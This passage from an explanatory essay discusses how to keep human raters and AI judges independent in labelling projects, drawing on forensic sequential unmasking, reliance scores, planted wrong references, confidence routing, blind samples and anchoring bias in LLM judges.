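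A rating project could easily adopt the last of these rules. A rater who was 55% sure could change the answer freely, but if a rater who was 95% sure changed theirs, the output would go to a second, blind rater. Dror and colleagues also mention forbidding changes to confident judgments altogether. That would be too strict for raters like the fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o, who were often wrong when they felt certain.

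In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to forensic work that involves no comparison with a suspect's sample. Examiners or their laboratory order all information by three criteria: how strongly it could bias them towards a conclusion, how open it is to interpretation, and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet that scores each criterion from 1 to 5, with high scores meaning that an examiner should see the information late or never. They give a colleague's conclusion about the same material a 4 for bias and a 5 for irrelevance, because a second examiner is supposed to provide an independent opinion. The suspect's sample also gets a 4 for bias but only a 1 for irrelevance, because the comparison requires it.

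By these criteria, raters should see an AI judge's verdict after the quotes it is based on. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest a similar order for fingerprint databases, which rank possible matches by similarity. A colleague runs the search and shuffles the results, and the examiner sees the ranking only after analyzing the shuffled prints. If the ranking changes the examiner's mind, they must document and justify the change.

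### Whether sequential unmasking works

There is fairly strong evidence that hiding a colleague's conclusion preserves independence. In *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, Mattijssen and colleagues compared two kinds of peer review in real firearms casework. Examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of conclusions when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion, but in only 12.5% when the second examiner did. The study does not show which conclusions were right. It also found that higher-status examiners' conclusions were more likely to become final, so whoever resolves a disagreement between a rater and an AI judge should perhaps not know which of them gave each answer.

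There is less evidence that the order of information improves final answers. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), Dror, Wolf and colleagues gave 252 people who work in death investigation four cases of a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but some got a story and scene photographs suggesting suicide, and others got ones suggesting homicide. Half the groups saw the autopsy photographs first, and the others saw them last. Participants gave an opinion after each step. The table shows how many final answers matched the story, excluding answers other than suicide or homicide.

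| Story | Autopsy photographs first | Story first |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 95% | 75% |
| Homicide | 94% | 95% |

The story still influenced participants' final answers when they saw the photographs first. The suicide story seems to have had more influence when it came last. This influence isn't necessarily a mistake, since the circumstances of a death are relevant and a wound alone may reveal little. Many participants also left questions unanswered.

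Showing the photographs first did make the story's influence visible. Participants changed 45.4% of their answers when they read the story after the photographs, but only 16.3% when they saw the photographs after the story. In the second case, nobody could tell what they would have concluded from the photographs alone. A staged reveal therefore reliably produces a record of independent judgments, but whether it also improves the final decision depends on how well people revise. The experiments on rate-then-reveal found mixed results, and none tested the full sequence of blind rating, evidence and verdict.

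Quigley-McBride and colleagues note that more forensic laboratories are adopting sequential unmasking, but few have published how they do it. The main drawback for a rating project is that people consider each output up to three times. That much review makes sense for an editor deciding whether to publish an article, but rarely for a hundred thousand training examples.

### Scoring the revisions

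A project that stores raters' first and final answers can measure how well they revise. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two scores for this, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives their exact definitions. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that raters correct when the reference is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the reference is wrong.

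Suppose raters score 60% and 75%. They correct 60% of the correctable answers and lose 25% of the endangered ones, so with 100 correctable and 40 endangered answers the net gain is

100 × 0.60 − 40 × 0.25 = 50 correct answers.

With 30 correctable and 60 endangered answers, it is only

30 × 0.60 − 60 × 0.25 = 3.

The raters revise equally well in both cases, but the second judge gives them fewer chances to correct wrong answers and more chances to abandon right ones. At these scores, showing the reference lowers accuracy when there are more than 2.4 endangered answers for every correctable one.

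Neither score means much alone. Raters who adopt every verdict score 100% and 0%, and raters who never change an answer score 0% and 100%. With yes-or-no answers, raters who switch at random in 30% of disagreements score about 30% and 70%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so a sum above 100% is a sign that raters can tell right references from wrong ones. In the example, the sum is 135%.

The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples helped people correct more of their mistakes than explanations that listed features. But people who saw examples kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations affected the first score but had no significant effect on the second.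 A project that tracked only corrected mistakes could choose a display that makes its raters easier to mislead.

The scores leave out some cases. A rater may start with the right answer, see a reference that agrees, and still end up wrong. Another may reject a wrong reference and replace a wrong first answer with the right one. Raees and Papangelis also caution that there is still limited research on whether such measures are valid across fields. The simplest check is to compare the accuracy of first and final answers over all outputs.

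### Planting wrong references

When a judge is rarely wrong, it is hard to measure how well raters resist its mistakes. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of 1,000 outputs, and raters working alone are right on 70% of the other 50. Then there are only about 35 outputs where the judge's verdict could lead raters to abandon a correct answer. If raters keep the correct answer on 75% of these, that estimate could easily be off by 14 points. A project can collect more such cases by adding outputs with known answers and showing raters a wrong verdict with each.

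Forensic laboratories already plant cases with known answers. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues) describes 21 tests that the Dutch police submitted as real cases to the Netherlands Forensic Institute in 2015 and 2016. These tested the examiners' conclusions. Adding a wrong reference to a planted case also tests whether people follow the reference.

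Comparing people who see different references for the same item shows how much the reference influences them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which people compared a perpetrator's face with possible matches that carried random similarity scores. They rated faces with higher scores as more similar. None of the candidates was the perpetrator, yet 74% of participants picked one. Everyone saw scores, so participants might have made some of these errors without them. A rating project should therefore show some raters the planted output with a correct verdict, some with a wrong one and some with none.

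Planted verdicts should resemble the judge's real mistakes. If a project reverses the verdict on an easy sentence, raters will notice, and they will seem more self-reliant than they are. It is more realistic to reuse the judge's earlier mistakes, along with the reasoning and confidence the judge originally gave.

Planted wrong verdicts should also be rare. If the judge is right 90% of the time and 2% of outputs carry a planted wrong verdict, raters see a judge that is right 88% of the time, which hardly changes how much they should trust it. At 20%, they see a judge that is right only 72% of the time. They may then learn to distrust it, and the test would no longer measure how they treat the real judge. The project can tell raters that some verdicts are planted, but not which ones. It must remove planted items before anyone uses the ratings for training, and it should never plant a wrong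 verdict where someone might act on it before the project can intervene.

### Routing uncertain outputs to people

Routing saves the most human work, but it requires a judge whose confidence shows when people are likely to do better.

1. The judge rates every output and reports its confidence.
2. Using test outputs, the project finds the confidence below which people are more accurate than the judge.
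3. The project accepts the judge's verdict above this threshold and sends the other outputs to people, who rate them blind or with evidence only.
4. Specialists check a random sample of the accepted verdicts.

In the Google DeepMind study, people rated 280 of the 1,918 sentences. At 25 ratings an hour and 5.5 ratings per sentence, this takes about 61 hours instead of 420, although sentences the judge is uncertain about may take longer than average. The exact threshold mattered little, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 gave higher accuracy than the judge alone. A new version of the judge needs a new threshold, because its confidence and its mistakes may change.

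The specialists are there to catch confident mistakes, which the DeepMind judge made on 7.6% of the 1,638 sentences above the threshold. A random tenth of those sentences would contain about 12 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. Ordinary raters could not do this check because their majority vote was wrong on about 18% of the same sentences, so most of their disagreements with the judge would be their own mistakes.

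Routing suits large sets of training data, where a few wrong labels may do less harm than leaving most outputs unrated. But confident mistakes tend to follow a pattern, such as trusting a certain kind of website, and the next model can learn that pattern. Routing can also help measure a model if the project corrects for the errors the specialists find. It works for single decisions only where a confident mistake is tolerable and no law requires a person to decide.

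### Keeping a random share blind

The DeepMind raters improved with practice until the full display harmed them, so a project has to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones. A permanent blind share makes this comparison routine:

1. Software randomly selects a share of outputs, such as 10%, for blind rating.
2. Raters assess the remaining outputs with the chosen display.
3. Some raters work only on the blind outputs, because people who have used the judge may carry its habits over.
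4. Each month, the project compares how often the two groups flag an output, agree with the judge and, where ground truth exists, give the right answer.

Suppose a project rates 5,000 outputs a month, 500 of them blind, and raters agree with the judge on 80% of the blind outputs and 90% of the others, where they see the judge's rating first. The margin of error on this ten-point gap is about four points, so seeing the judge's rating clearly changes how raters rate. A two-point gap would take many months to detect. If raters start flagging more outputs in both groups at the same time, seeing the judge's rating is probably not the cause, and the outputs or the raters' standards may have changed.

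A growing gap in agreement could mean that raters are adopting the judge's mistakes or that they are learning to use a good judge. To find out which, the project needs ground truth for a random sample of outputs, rather than only for those where the rater and the judge disagree.

Blind rating can take much longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked an AI system's labels for the emotions that Polish texts might evoke. When they could see the labels, the annotators agreed with each other and with the system 70% to 80% of the time. Agreement was only slightly lower when they worked blind, but they took about 50% longer, so the team showed them the labels for the remaining 160 texts.

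This was a reasonable choice for a small team, and the small drop in agreement suggests that the labels did not influence the annotators much. But the study had only two annotators and no ground truth, and the team used the annotators' labels to judge how reliable the AI system was, which is a reason to have them label at least some outputs blind. If blind rating takes 50% longer, keeping 10% of outputs blind adds only 5% to the total time. It may add even less, since the crowdworkers who labeled conversations with GPT-4's suggestions saved no time.

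Duolingo made the opposite choice for a dataset of short sentences labeled by what they reveal about the speaker. For example, "My grandchildren are playing a lot" suggests an elderly speaker. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, had the main annotators label the sentences before anyone considered a model's answer, citing the risk that suggestions would influence their labels. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements between the annotators and the model, along with a random sample. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence for changing it.

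The random sample matters because, when an expert reviews only the disagreements, any yes-or-no label that changes will change to match the model's. Suppose an annotator's labels differ from a model's on 200 of 1,000 sentences, and the expert changes 50 of them. Agreement with the model rises from 80% to 85%, but mistakes that the annotator and the model share remain hidden. Duolingo's annotators were not fully independent of AI, since the team had used GPT-4o to help refine the guidelines and had used model predictions to choose which sentences to relabel.

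### Blinding the AI judge

An AI judge can also lose its independence if its prompt contains an earlier rating. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, for a total of 192,000 evaluations. Some prompts contained only the text and the scoring criteria. Others also presented the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from those below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

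Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of passing scores Claude gave fell by 22 percentage points. These are not the newest models, and the effect varied so much between them that a developer would have to test each new judge.

The model may have reacted mainly to being told that an earlier attempt had failed, rather than to the score itself. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment does not show whether a high score would have raised the ratings.

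Kapetanovic and colleagues then planted wrong labels in a real task, sorting marketing messages that people had already labeled by whether they broke a set of rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of another model's mistakes when it did not see the wrong labels, but only 11.3% when it did. Of 167 other messages that it classified correctly without a label, it switched to the planted wrong label on 17 (about 10%). Planting wrong references is easier with an AI judge than with people, because a judge with no memory between calls can't learn from earlier items to distrust the references.

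An instruction to disregard earlier ratings removed the average loss of accuracy in the marketing task, but it did not reduce the drop in scores when GPT-4.1 graded a summary. Telling the model to reason step by step increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The safest approach is to leave earlier ratings out of the prompt.

A project that combines ratings afterwards therefore has to hide the raters' answers from the judge and the judge's answers from the raters. If it asks the judge to reassess an output after a rater objects, it should pass on the rater's evidence but neither side's verdict. Scores can also enter the prompt through examples. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies a bias that comes from the score attached to a reference answer. Dietz warns about feeding people's corrections back to the judge as examples, because if those people saw the judge's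 score before correcting it, the judge learns from labels it has already influenced.
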